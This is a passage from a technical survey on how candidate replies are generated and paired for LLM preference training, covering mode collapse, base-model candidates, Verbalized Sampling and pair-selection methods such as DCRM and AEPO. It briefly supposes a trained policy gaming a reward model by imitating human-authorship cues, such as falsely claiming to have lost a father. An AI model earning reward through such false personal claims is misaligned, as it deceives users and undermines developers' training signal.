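The win rate measures only how strongly a reply expresses a value, so a model that became more traditional but less helpful would still count as a success. With β at 0.05, DPO training for self-expression values made the 70-billion-parameter model produce strings of numbers or repeat itself, so the researchers raised β to 0.2 for that case.

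The test also covers only two dimensions of values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their positive result weaker than their negative one. If training on ordinary candidates can't teach a model even these broad and well-studied dimensions, it probably can't teach subtler ones either. But the success of asking for variety may not extend to preferences about, say, humour or how much to question the user's assumptions, because a model asked for "diverse values" varies what it associates with that phrase.

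The requested replies may also be stereotyped. In one of the sets for the procrastinating user, Llama wrote "As someone who values productivity, I have to ask", which is an odd claim for an assistant and probably not how a productive person would put it. When the researchers later collected human choices, they told the model not to use openings such as "As a X" or "From Y perspective". A reply without such an opening may still be a caricature. For example, a grieving believer might see three well-written secular replies and one heavy-handed sermon. She may pick a secular reply because it is better written, and the dataset would then record that a religious person prefers secular comfort.

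### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset. In 2025, 3,603 people in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, each a choice among four replies. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Half of the people completed at least 26 conversations, compared with a median of 6 in PRISM, so a developer has more data for estimating each person's preferences.

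In the first turn of each conversation, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote three replies in one call, under the instruction to represent diverse values, and a fourth in its default manner. In later turns it wrote all four under that instruction. The first turn therefore shows how often people prefer the default reply to the deliberately varied ones. At least ten people judged the same set of replies for each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how much they disagree.

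The annotators followed instructions to give their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. They explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, so the dataset records some preferences that the choices alone don't show. The researchers tested attention with comparisons in which only one of the four replies was relevant, and removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality checks.

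The shared prompts leave out some of the subjects on which values matter most, because Llama, which wrote them, was instructed to avoid mental and emotional health, politics and several other topics. That would probably rule out a prompt like "I'm struggling with a loss". After answering these, annotators wrote their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to raise something important to them, such as religion or family.

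The annotators are also less representative than the survey's participants. All of them needed some English, 69% of those in India were men, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers released a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country's population on age, gender and ethnicity, but not education. A single Llama model wrote all the candidates, so values it does not associate with "diverse values" will be scarce in every language.

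### When changed prompts did not help

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) were more pessimistic about simple remedies in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They took 742 books from Goodreads with ten human reviews each, and had several models write ten reviews of each book in separate calls. A classifier labelled each review positive or negative. All ten human reviews were classified as positive for 2.8% of books, compared with 82.1% for reviews by Llama-2-13b-chat, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and 100% for those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

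The researchers first changed the sampling, trying temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, different values of top-p, and a schedule that lowered the temperature from 10 to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens. None of these closed the gap, and high temperatures damaged the text. They counted a review as valid if its perplexity was at most 20. At a temperature of 1.5 without top-p, only 51% of Llama-2-13b-chat's reviews passed. With top-p at 0.9, 99% did, which fits the earlier calculation about unsuitable tokens. Perplexity is an imperfect test of quality because it also penalises good but unusual text, but a model that fails this test on half its output is hardly a practical source of candidates.

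They then changed the prompt, asking for a review as if the model were one of ten named people. At a temperature of 1.2, this lowered the share of books with only positive reviews from 82.1% to 58.1%. If every book had the same chance of a negative review, the share of negative reviews would have risen from about 2% to about 5%, compared with 30% for the human reviewers. The new prompt barely affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which still gave only positive reviews to 98.9% and 97.6% of books.

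Less variety is not always worse. Wu and colleagues also had models solve programming problems, and GPT-4's and Claude 3 Sonnet's solutions were more alike than people's but more than twice as likely to be correct. If a question has only one right answer, a developer who asks a model for four different answers may get three wrong ones.

Both of their main prompts ask for a single review per call. Zhang and colleagues instead asked for all four replies at once, so the model could see its first reply when it wrote the second. The studies also differ in other ways, including the tasks and the age of the models, but newer work suggests that the number of replies per call matters a good deal.

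### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave models simple random choices to make. They asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. In another test they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they ruled out 42, more than half of the answers were 37.

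Raising the temperature can't repair this because the gap between the model's logits, the scores it turns into probabilities, is too large. The logit of A was 14.75 above that of B, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely at a temperature of 1. At 2, the highest OpenAI's interface allows, A is still about 1,600 times as likely. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, at which the other tokens in the vocabulary would together be far more likely than A and B. Without any instruction about percentages the gap was 6.5, so asking for a 70/30 split made the answers less varied.

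Yet the same model gave almost exactly the right proportions when the researchers asked for a list of 20 answers in one call. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Averaged over five tasks, the error was 0.52 for separate calls and 0.03 for lists. The error for separate calls stayed above 0.4 when the researchers named the bias in the prompt, showed examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

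Longer lists reduced the error. With lists of one answer, it was as large as in separate calls. With two answers it fell by about half or more on most tasks, and with 20 it was between 0 and 0.08 on all of them. In a list, the model can take its earlier answers into account and write a B after several As. Separate calls don't include those answers, so each one starts from the same lopsided probabilities.

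Lists also worked for all five of the other models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Separate calls missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests. The degree of collapse varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 as its random number in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers.

Jang and colleagues found similar behaviour on real opinions. They took 100 survey questions from the Pew Research Center and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. For a smaller sample, they repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations. In a test on 13 questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the error only from 0.479 to 0.463. Across all 100 questions, the personas' answers differed from the real survey results by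 0.46, while the percentages GPT-4o gave when asked for them in a single request differed by 0.22.

This helps explain the gap between the two studies of longer replies. Naming a reviewer in the prompt, as Wu and colleagues did, works much like assigning a persona. It may change which answer the model gives, but each call still produces a typical one. Asking for four replies with diverse values works more like asking for a list. This explanation is an inference, though, because Jang and colleagues tested only short answers, and Wu and colleagues' main prompts did not ask for ten reviews of a book in one call, which would test it directly. Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method covered in the next section, also asks for several answers at once.

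Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to tuning. In three model families, the instruction-tuned versions had average errors of 0.34 to 0.54 in separate calls, compared with 0.19 to 0.20 for their base models. In the OLMo 2 family, the error grew at each stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. This supports the earlier point that a tuned model is a poor source of candidates for the next round, at least when the developer draws them independently.

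### Variety within a set and between sets

Lists can vary little from one request to the next. When Jang and colleagues asked for the same list ten times, the answers came in nearly the same order each time, with correlations of 0.96 or more. The model appears to construct one suitable list and repeat it. If longer replies behave the same way, a developer who asks ten times for four diverse replies to the grieving user may get the same four kinds each time, perhaps in the same order. The whole pool would then contain only four kinds of reply. Raters who favour whatever comes first would also tend to favour the same kind, unless the developer shuffles the order.

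Rewording the prompt between calls can add variety that a list lacks. On open-ended survey questions, such as where a person gets their news, Jang and colleagues replaced a fixed prompt with one drawn at random from ten paraphrases for each call. The entropy of the answers rose by 0.98 nats on average over four models, equivalent to about 2.7 times as many equally common answers. Changing only the spacing and punctuation raised it by 0.01. Where the answers were already varied, paraphrasing made little difference or slightly reduced the variety. A developer could combine the two methods by asking for four diverse replies under several wordings.

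Neither method can supply a reply that the model would not write under any wording of the prompt. A list reflects the model's estimate of how people differ, and in the survey test that estimate was still wrong by 0.22 on average. The error is easy to measure when Pew has already asked people the question, but the developer of a preference dataset has no such figures to check against and cannot tell from the candidate sets which values the model has overlooked.

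## Base models and human writers as sources of candidates

A developer who suspects that a tuned model has overlooked some values can collect responses from its base model, which has not been tuned, or from human writers. Either might mention prayer, as the grieving believer wanted, but raters may reject such a reply for its errors or odd phrasing.

### Getting a base model to answer

Because a base model only continues text, the developer has to write something that a reply would naturally follow. One way is to lay out the prompt like an advice column, with the user's message under one heading and the space under the next left empty for the reply. Another is to write the first few words of the reply. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) got stories from base models by starting the stories with "Once upon a time".

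The developer can give the model more guidance by putting several messages with good replies above the new one, in the same layout. The model tends to copy the length and tone of these replies, and probably their content too. Three secular replies to grieving users make a fourth secular reply more likely, so the developer should vary the examples between calls.

The last step is to filter the replies. A base model may finish its reply and then invent another letter, which the developer can cut off at the next heading. Some replies ignore the message altogether. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, gave models brief instructions without examples, discarded outputs that broke the rules of the task, and kept sampling until enough had passed. They collected 1,500 valid numbers per model for one task and 20 poems of exactly four lines for another.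 Rules like these don't remove a four-line poem that makes no sense.

### What tuning takes away

West and Potts compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three came from stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, and the fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

They first asked the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models' answers were spread much more evenly, but 7 was still the most common, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

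When the models wrote ten numbers in one call, the tuned models' numbers became far more evenly distributed but repeated too rarely. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain at least one repeat 99.8% of the time and most often contain three. The base models' lists also had three repeats most often, while the tuned models' lists most often had none. A short list from a tuned model therefore repeats answers less often than it should.

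The second task was a pair of games against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities for its next move and chose the best counter. In the hiding game, the model picked a spot and the opponent searched one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B / 70B | Hide and seek, 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 / 0 | 71 / 71 |
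| Base | −22 / −15 | 34 / 51 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning only | −25 / −21 | −18 / 6 |
| Tülu, with DPO | −35 / −34 | −50 / −30 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40 / −34 | −55 / −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −37 / −50 | −13 / −38 |

Supervised fine-tuning made results only slightly worse in the first game but much worse in the second, and the later stages of the Tülu recipe made them worse in both. Even the base models were far from random.

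The last task is closer to preference data. The base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model, all with 70 billion parameters, wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, West and Potts took five poems from each model and had people compare them in pairs. Some raters chose the more original poem, others the more pleasant one, and others the one they preferred. The four topics and three criteria made 12 contests, with 60 comparisons each.

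The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most pleasant on none and the most preferred on one. Its poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for preference. Across all the poems, originality was almost uncorrelated with preference (−0.08), while pleasantness was modestly correlated with it (0.34). Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, so the individual rankings are noisy, but the pattern suggests that raters noticed originality and did not reward it. A developer who trained a model on the preference choices would mostly have taught it to avoid poems like the base model's.

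### How varied and how good

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, measured the trade-off between variety and quality. They sampled ten replies from Llama-3-8B and ten from its tuned version for each of a set of real users' prompts, and grouped replies with equivalent meanings. The base model's replies fell into 8.1 groups on average and the tuned model's into 2.6. A reward model gave the base replies an average score of 1.3 and the tuned replies 7.6. Some of the base model's variety is probably error, because three replies that miss the point in different ways count as three groups.

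The gap in variety between base and tuned models grows with model size, so developers stand to gain more from the base versions of larger models. Springer and colleagues had a model label stories by genre, location, main character's name and five other features, and measured how much the labels varied. Among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking a tuned model for several different stories at once narrowed the gap but did not close it.

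### When a model varies more than people do

More variety is useful only up to a point, and human answers are one way to find that point. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 70/30 between two answers, the probability is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A model that always gives the first answer has a collision probability of 1, or 1.7 times the human value. A model that splits 50/50 has 0.50, or 0.86 times the human value, so it varies too much. The ratio to the human value does not measure whether the model favours the answer most people give, since a model that split 30/70 would also have a ratio of 1.

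Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Three of the models varied too little, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a median ratio close to 1. On programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of correct human solutions. The median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Gemma models varying too little and both Qwen models too much. The models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the extra variety may come from wrong solutions.

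They also derived why a model trained on limited data can miss in either direction. Let p be the people's probabilities, q the model's, and b the average error of q over many training runs. The expected gap in collision probability is

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \operatorname{variance}(q) + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\, p \cdot b$$

The first two terms can only increase repetition. The third is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers people favour. For the 50/50 model above, b is (−0.2, 0.2), so the second term is 0.08 and the third is −0.16. With no variance between runs, the gap is −0.08, which matches 0.50 − 0.58.

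When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the models on people's survey answers, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys after about 3,000 examples. Fewer examples could make the results worse, and the model that began near 1 rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

This seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on more examples made stories less varied. The difference probably comes from the kind of examples used. Fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety of its training data, and survey answers from thousands of people are more varied than ordinary instruction data.

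### Raters' taste for typical text

Human raters may score an unusual reply lower even when it is well written. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, the tendency to prefer text that is more probable under a base model when quality is equal. They suggest that people like what is familiar and easy to process, as psychologists have found in other settings.

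Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. They computed each response's average log-probability per token under a large base model, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see how well the difference in log-probability predicted which response people had rated as more helpful.

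The coefficient was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. If one response's tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as the other's, a coefficient of 0.57 gives that response a 64% chance of winning. Most pairs differ less than that. A difference of one standard deviation raises the chance from 50% to about 59%. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, the coefficient was 0.46 to 0.49.

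Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. One may be rambling or badly organised, which would make it both less probable and less helpful. Longer responses may also have higher log-probabilities per token, and raters may like them for their detail. The 59% therefore probably overestimates how much people favour typical text for its own sake.

A second test covered four more datasets and five smaller base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because the test did not control for correctness and because GPT-4, rather than people, made the choices in one dataset.

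### What the bias does in training

Zhang, Yu and colleagues add the bias to the reward as α log π_ref(y | x), where π_ref is the base model. The optimal policy then becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; \exp\big(r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where r_true is the reward without the bias. An exponent above one makes probable responses more probable still, as a low temperature does. When many replies are equally good, the bias breaks the tie in favour of the most typical, even if the reward model fits the raters perfectly.

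With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is only about 1.03 for a 200-token response. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the measurement uses the average per token, so α has to be divided by 200. Without that correction, the exponent would be 6.7, a drastic narrowing.

Even a small exponent has an effect over 200 tokens. Suppose raters like religious and secular comfort equally, but the religious reply's tokens are on average 18% less probable. The bias lowers the religious reply's score by 0.11 points, and with β at 0.1 its odds fall by a factor of about 3. If the reference policy offered religious comfort 5% of the time, the trained policy would offer it 1.7% of the time.

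The bias toward typical text can count against base-model candidates, even though a base model defines what is typical. A base model sampled at temperature 1 often produces improbable wording, while a tuned model stays closer to the base model's most typical replies.

### Errors that count against an idea

Errors do more damage than the bias. Suppose every pair shown to raters has one reply from a base model and one from a tuned model. The base model offers religious comfort 30% of the time and the tuned model 5%. The raters have no view on religion, but they reject the base model's reply 90% of the time because it rambles or contains mistakes.

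In 28.5% of pairs, only the base model's reply is religious, and it wins a tenth of the time. In 3.5% of pairs, only the tuned model's reply is religious, and it wins nine tenths of the time. Religious replies therefore win 19% of their comparisons with secular ones. A reward model could learn that the religious replies lost because of their mistakes, since the data also contains rambling secular replies and clean religious ones. But there are only a few clean religious replies, and if the mistakes are hard to recognise, religious content is an easier signal. DPO would lower the probability of each rejected reply as a whole, including any prayers in it.

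### Repairing base-model candidates

The most direct remedy is to show raters a base-model reply only beside one that is about as good. In the example, if the base model's replies won half their comparisons, religious replies would win half of theirs. Matching on correctness alone would leave some of the problem, as the HelpSteer pairs show. The developer also has to discard many base-model replies to find good ones. If a reward model does the selecting, it may discard good but unusual replies because it scores predictable text higher.

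Filtering can also take rarity into account. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps rare but high-quality responses when it builds preference pairs. Wang, Yang and colleagues say such training methods are effective at increasing variety but can weaken safety and helpfulness.

Light editing by a person or a tuned model would keep the idea and repair the prose, though the model might also replace the unusual parts with typical ones. The nearest test covers only characters' names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories with placeholders for the names. Each model then proposed several sets of names, and a program chose among them, favouring names that had not come up often. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Banning the overused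 names instead moved the repetition to other names and more than halved the share of names found in civil registers. Editing out one cliché may likewise introduce another.

A fourth option combines the two models within a single response. In the method of Wang, Yang and colleagues, a router decides before each word whether the base or the tuned model should supply it. One rule picks the base model when the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, which suggests that several continuations are plausible. After "Take comfort in", for example, the base model might supply "God", and the tuned model would then supply most of the predictable words. Other rules give punctuation or function words such as "and" to the tuned model. Raising the threshold gives more words to the base model and makes the text more varied.

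Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this with two pairs of models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on instructions, conversations and stories. Their best router improved a combined measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternative that needs no training, and human ratings supported the result. The router also did better than pooling half of the outputs from each model, as a developer with a mixed candidate pool would. The router requires access to both models' weights, which a developer tuning its own model has.

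Tuning can also preserve more variety. Springer and colleagues pre-trained models on documents that began with short notes on their topic and content. During fine-tuning, they left the notes out of the loss, so the model kept its original range of notes while learning to write better replies. A 2.5-billion-parameter model that wrote a note before each story closed about 85% of the gap in variety with the base model. However, the notes have to be in the pre-training data, so the method can't help with existing models.

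### Verbalized Sampling as a substitute

Prompting a tuned model can recover some of its base model's variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the developer asks the model for, say, five responses and has it state a probability for each. A variant asks only for responses with probabilities below 0.10. On poems, the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model scored 45.4% on a measure of variety based on embeddings. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with ordinary prompting and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling, two thirds of the base model's score.

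Human raters also saw more variety. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave pairs of poems 1.90 with ordinary prompting, 2.07 when the prompt asked for a plain list and 2.39 with Verbalized Sampling. For jokes, the scores were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list.

It is unclear how much the stated probabilities add. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers, on simple questions with many answers. When the models could give up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the valid ones with Verbalized Sampling and 92.8% with the plain request. Llama 8B covered 89.3% and 92.4%. These are short factual answers, so the probabilities may matter more for poems.

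None of this shows how base-model candidates would affect a model trained on human preferences. West and Potts collected human choices between poems from base and tuned models but did not train a model on them. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured the outputs of their combined models, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured bias in existing data. A direct test would keep the prompts, raters, number of comparisons and training method the same, and replace one tuned candidate in each set with one from a base model.

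### Candidates written by people

Early preference data included human-written candidates. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Raters compared summaries from several models, and some comparisons included the reference summary, which the post's author had written. Models trained on these choices wrote summaries that raters preferred to the references. The references were written for other Reddit users, not for raters with a scoring guide, so this result doesn't show that people summarise badly.

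Published stories and forum answers offer more variety than models do. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite an estimate that plots in human writing are 7 to 9 times as varied as plots in model output. Wu and colleagues found that people's book reviews were also far more mixed than models' reviews. Much of this variety comes from having many writers. A single hired writer would probably offer the grieving user much the same comfort every time, so a developer would need to recruit writers with different beliefs.

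Human text also carries signs of who wrote it. A forum answer may have typos, no headings and a line such as "when my father died, I...", while a model's answer has tidy paragraphs and a polite opening. Raters who trust personal experience or prefer polished prose may respond to these signs instead of the advice. Forum votes add another distortion because early answers have more time to collect them.

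A reward model can learn the same signs. If each pair has one human answer and one model answer, and raters choose the human one 70% of the time, a reward model that only recognises human writing would be right on 70% of pairs without learning anything about good advice. During training, the policy produces all the responses, so it would earn a higher score by imitating the signs, perhaps by claiming to have lost a father. The risk is greatest in datasets where the human response is always labelled as preferred over the model's own.

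A developer can reduce the problem by giving writers the same length and format requirements as the models, removing personal claims that an assistant could not truthfully make, and including pairs in which people wrote both candidates. A simple check is to train a classifier to guess whether a person or a model wrote each candidate. If its guesses predict the raters' choices, the raters may be responding to authorship or to a real difference in quality. Pairs with two human-written candidates help to distinguish these explanations, because both candidates have the same kind of author.

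Another option is to fine-tune a model on human replies and use it to write candidates. The survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues suggest that such a model can give answers as varied as those of the people it learned from, and the developer can give its replies the same format as the other candidates. But those experiments used multiple-choice answers and short programs, so the result may not hold for replies that take several paragraphs, such as comforting a grieving stranger.

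## Which candidates to put side by side

A developer with a varied pool still has to decide which candidates a rater compares. The choice matters because, as in the last section's example, raters may reject a religious reply for its errors when they compare it with a cleaner one.

### Three kinds of pair

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) compares three ways of building pairs. Same-source pairs contain two responses from one model, and mixed pairs contain responses from two models. In both cases, a reward model picks the winner. Fixed-winner pairs also contain responses from two models, but the stronger model's response always counts as the winner, so no judging is needed.

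The experiments used 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with Gemma-2-9B as the stronger outside model and Mistral-7B as the weaker one. Each same-source pair consisted of the two responses, out of five sampled, that the reward model scored furthest apart. Three small chat models were then trained with DPO. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard report win rates against versions of GPT-4, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

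| Training pairs | Winner | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.6 | 5.41 | 8.9 |
| Two from the model itself | Reward model's choice | 22.4 | 5.55 | 16.7 |
| Two from Gemma | Reward model's choice | 15.9 | 5.50 | 11.6 |
| Two from Mistral | Reward model's choice | 15.5 | 5.40 | 10.4 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Reward model's choice | 14.1 | 5.52 | 10.6 |
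| The same Gemma and Mistral pairs | Always Gemma | 13.3 | 5.24 | 6.7 |

The last two rows use identical pairs and differ only in their labels. The reward model preferred Gemma's response about 70% of the time, so the fixed rule reversed roughly 30% of the labels. Training on the fixed labels left the model worse than no training on two of the three benchmarks. With Llama-3.2-1B as the trained model, the fixed labels again did worse than the reward model's on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, though slightly better on Arena-Hard. (The paper gives two AlpacaEval figures for that run, 10.3 and 17.8, but both are below the 20.0 for the reward model's labels.)

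The model's own responses made the best pairs here. The evidence that mixed pairs are worse than same-source pairs from an outside model is weaker, because the mixed pairs had only one sample from each source. When Huang and Goyal used the reward model to pick the pair with the widest reward gap from several Gemma and several Mistral responses, training on mixed pairs gave a score of 16.2 on AlpacaEval, slightly higher than training on same-source pairs from either model.

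### A measure of useful difference

The two responses in a pair differ in ways that a developer wants the model to learn, such as accuracy, and in ways that are beside the point, such as the choice of synonyms. Huang and Goyal estimate the proportion with the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\mathrm{DCRM}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

The numerator grows with the gap between the reward model's scores for the winner and the loser. In the denominator, e is the edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and p is the gap between the log-probabilities that the reference policy assigns to the two responses. If two pairs have the same reward gap, but one has an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability gap of 30 while the other has 540 and 230, the first pair scores 1.8 times as high.

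Datasets with higher average DCRM tended to produce larger gains, with correlations of 0.59 for AlpacaEval, 0.49 for Arena-Hard and 0.20 for MT-Bench. For AlpacaEval, the log-probability gap alone predicted gains almost as well (−0.55), so the full formula adds little.

Developers can also use DCRM to choose the pairs. Given several responses to a prompt, they compute it for every pair and keep the pair with the highest value. For Llama-2-7B-Chat and mixed pairs, this gave 16.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.2 when pairs were chosen by reward gap alone. For Llama-3.2-1B, it gave 24.5 compared with 21.7. The reward gap is still essential. When Huang and Goyal ignored it and chose the most similar pair of the model's own responses, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 14.8 instead of 22.4.

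This measure selects the wrong pairs for preferences on which people disagree. If a prayer and a secular reply have equal scores, the numerator is zero and the measure skips the pair, as does Haldar and colleagues' half-point rule.

### Choosing two replies out of 128

Picking pairs by reward gap requires a score for every candidate, which is expensive when people do the rating. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, choose the pair before anyone rates it. Their method, AEPO, samples N responses to each prompt (up to 128) and computes an embedding of each. It then selects a subset Y of k responses, usually two, and only those go to the rater. The rater's favourite becomes the winner and the other the loser. The subset is the one that maximises

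$$\sum_{y \in Y} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \neq y} u(y, y') \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{k} \sum_{y \in Y}\; \sum_{y' \in Y,\, y' \neq y} u(y, y')$$

where u is the similarity of two embeddings. The first term is each chosen response's average similarity to all the samples. It stands in for quality, because in tasks such as translation the output that most resembles the others tends to be good. The second term penalises similarity within the subset, with a strength λ. Like negatively correlated sampling, it makes a second reply of the same kind less attractive.

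The first term really measures how typical a response is, so the value of λ matters a great deal. Suppose a model writes ten replies to the grieving user, eight of them secular, one a prayer and one off-topic. Two secular replies have a similarity of 0.8, a secular reply and the prayer 0.6, and the off-topic reply has 0.2 with everything else. The objective then gives these values:

| Pair | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
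|---|---|---|---|
| Two secular replies | **0.88** | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| A secular reply and the prayer | 0.84 | **0.69** | 0.54 |
| A secular reply and the off-topic one | 0.72 | 0.67 | **0.62** |

The rater sees the prayer only if λ is between 0.7 and 0.8. A lower value gives her two secular replies, and a higher one gives her the off-topic reply. A developer should therefore remove bad replies before applying the objective. Jinnai and Honda sampled from a tuned model with top-p at 0.9, so off-topic replies were probably rare in their experiments.

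Each method compared had the same budget of two ratings per available prompt, with a reward model as the rater. The main rival, West-of-N, rates all N responses to a prompt and pairs the best with the worst, so it covers fewer prompts as N grows. The table shows how often the trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat its starting version on the AlpacaFarm dataset, according to two other reward models.

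| Method | Share of prompts used | Eurus | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses (top-p 0.9) | All | 57.1% | 55.5% |
| West-of-N, 4 responses | 1/2 | 58.2% | 56.6% |
| West-of-N, 128 responses | 1/64 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| AEPO, λ = 0 | All | 55.3% | 54.9% |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | All | 60.3% | 57.0% |

With λ at 0, AEPO shows raters the two most typical replies and does worse than random choice. With λ at 1, it beats random choice by about 3 points with one judge and 1.5 with the other. It also beat random choice on Anthropic's harmlessness data (71.6% to 68.3% with Eurus as the judge). On the helpfulness data, it was about level with random choice under Eurus and slightly behind under PairRM. Rating all 128 responses to every prompt, which takes 64 times as many ratings, reached 67.3% on AlpacaFarm, so careful selection provides only part of the gain from more rating.

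### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Geng and colleagues, proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could write better responses than either, so the absolute quality of a pair may matter less than expected.

An experiment with bold section headings illustrates this. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 headings per response on average. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4 because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs where three headings beat two raised it to 81.1, until nearly every word was a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1. The comparisons taught the model to use more or fewer headings, but not how many to use. Similarly, a dataset in which replies that mention God always beat replies that don't could teach a model to preach, unless overlong sermons lose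 in other pairs.

The larger experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised fine-tuned model that the Tülu 3 recipe trains further. Geng and colleagues replaced the recipe's strong candidates with pairs of responses from two small models, and always labelled the response from the larger of the two as the winner. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the winners | Score after training |
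|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several strong models | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs scored as well as the original data, although GPT-4o had rated the original winners higher (4.44 out of 5, against 3.98). GPT-4o agreed with the labels based on model size 80.5% of the time, and replacing those labels with its choices gave about the same score, 62.9.

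Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one from each pair of seven Qwen models. The benefit of training grew with the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses up to about 0.55 points, as scored by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Using responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and either the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse than it was before training. Both responses in a pair became less probable during training, which may be especially harmful when both are much better than anything the model usually writes.

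A proof for a simple classifier suggests why pairs from weak teachers work. It represents each model as a direction and measures accuracy by how closely that direction aligns with the correct one, where 1 is perfect. Training moves the student towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker. If the teachers' alignments are 0.3 and 0.1, the difference between their directions still has a component of 0.2 along the correct one. The student improves if this component, multiplied by one minus the square of the student's own alignment, is larger than the overlap between the student's errors and the teachers'. For a student with an alignment of 0.8, the product is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072. With many dimensions, unrelated errors barely overlap, so most pairs of teachers meet this condition.

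### When one model always wins

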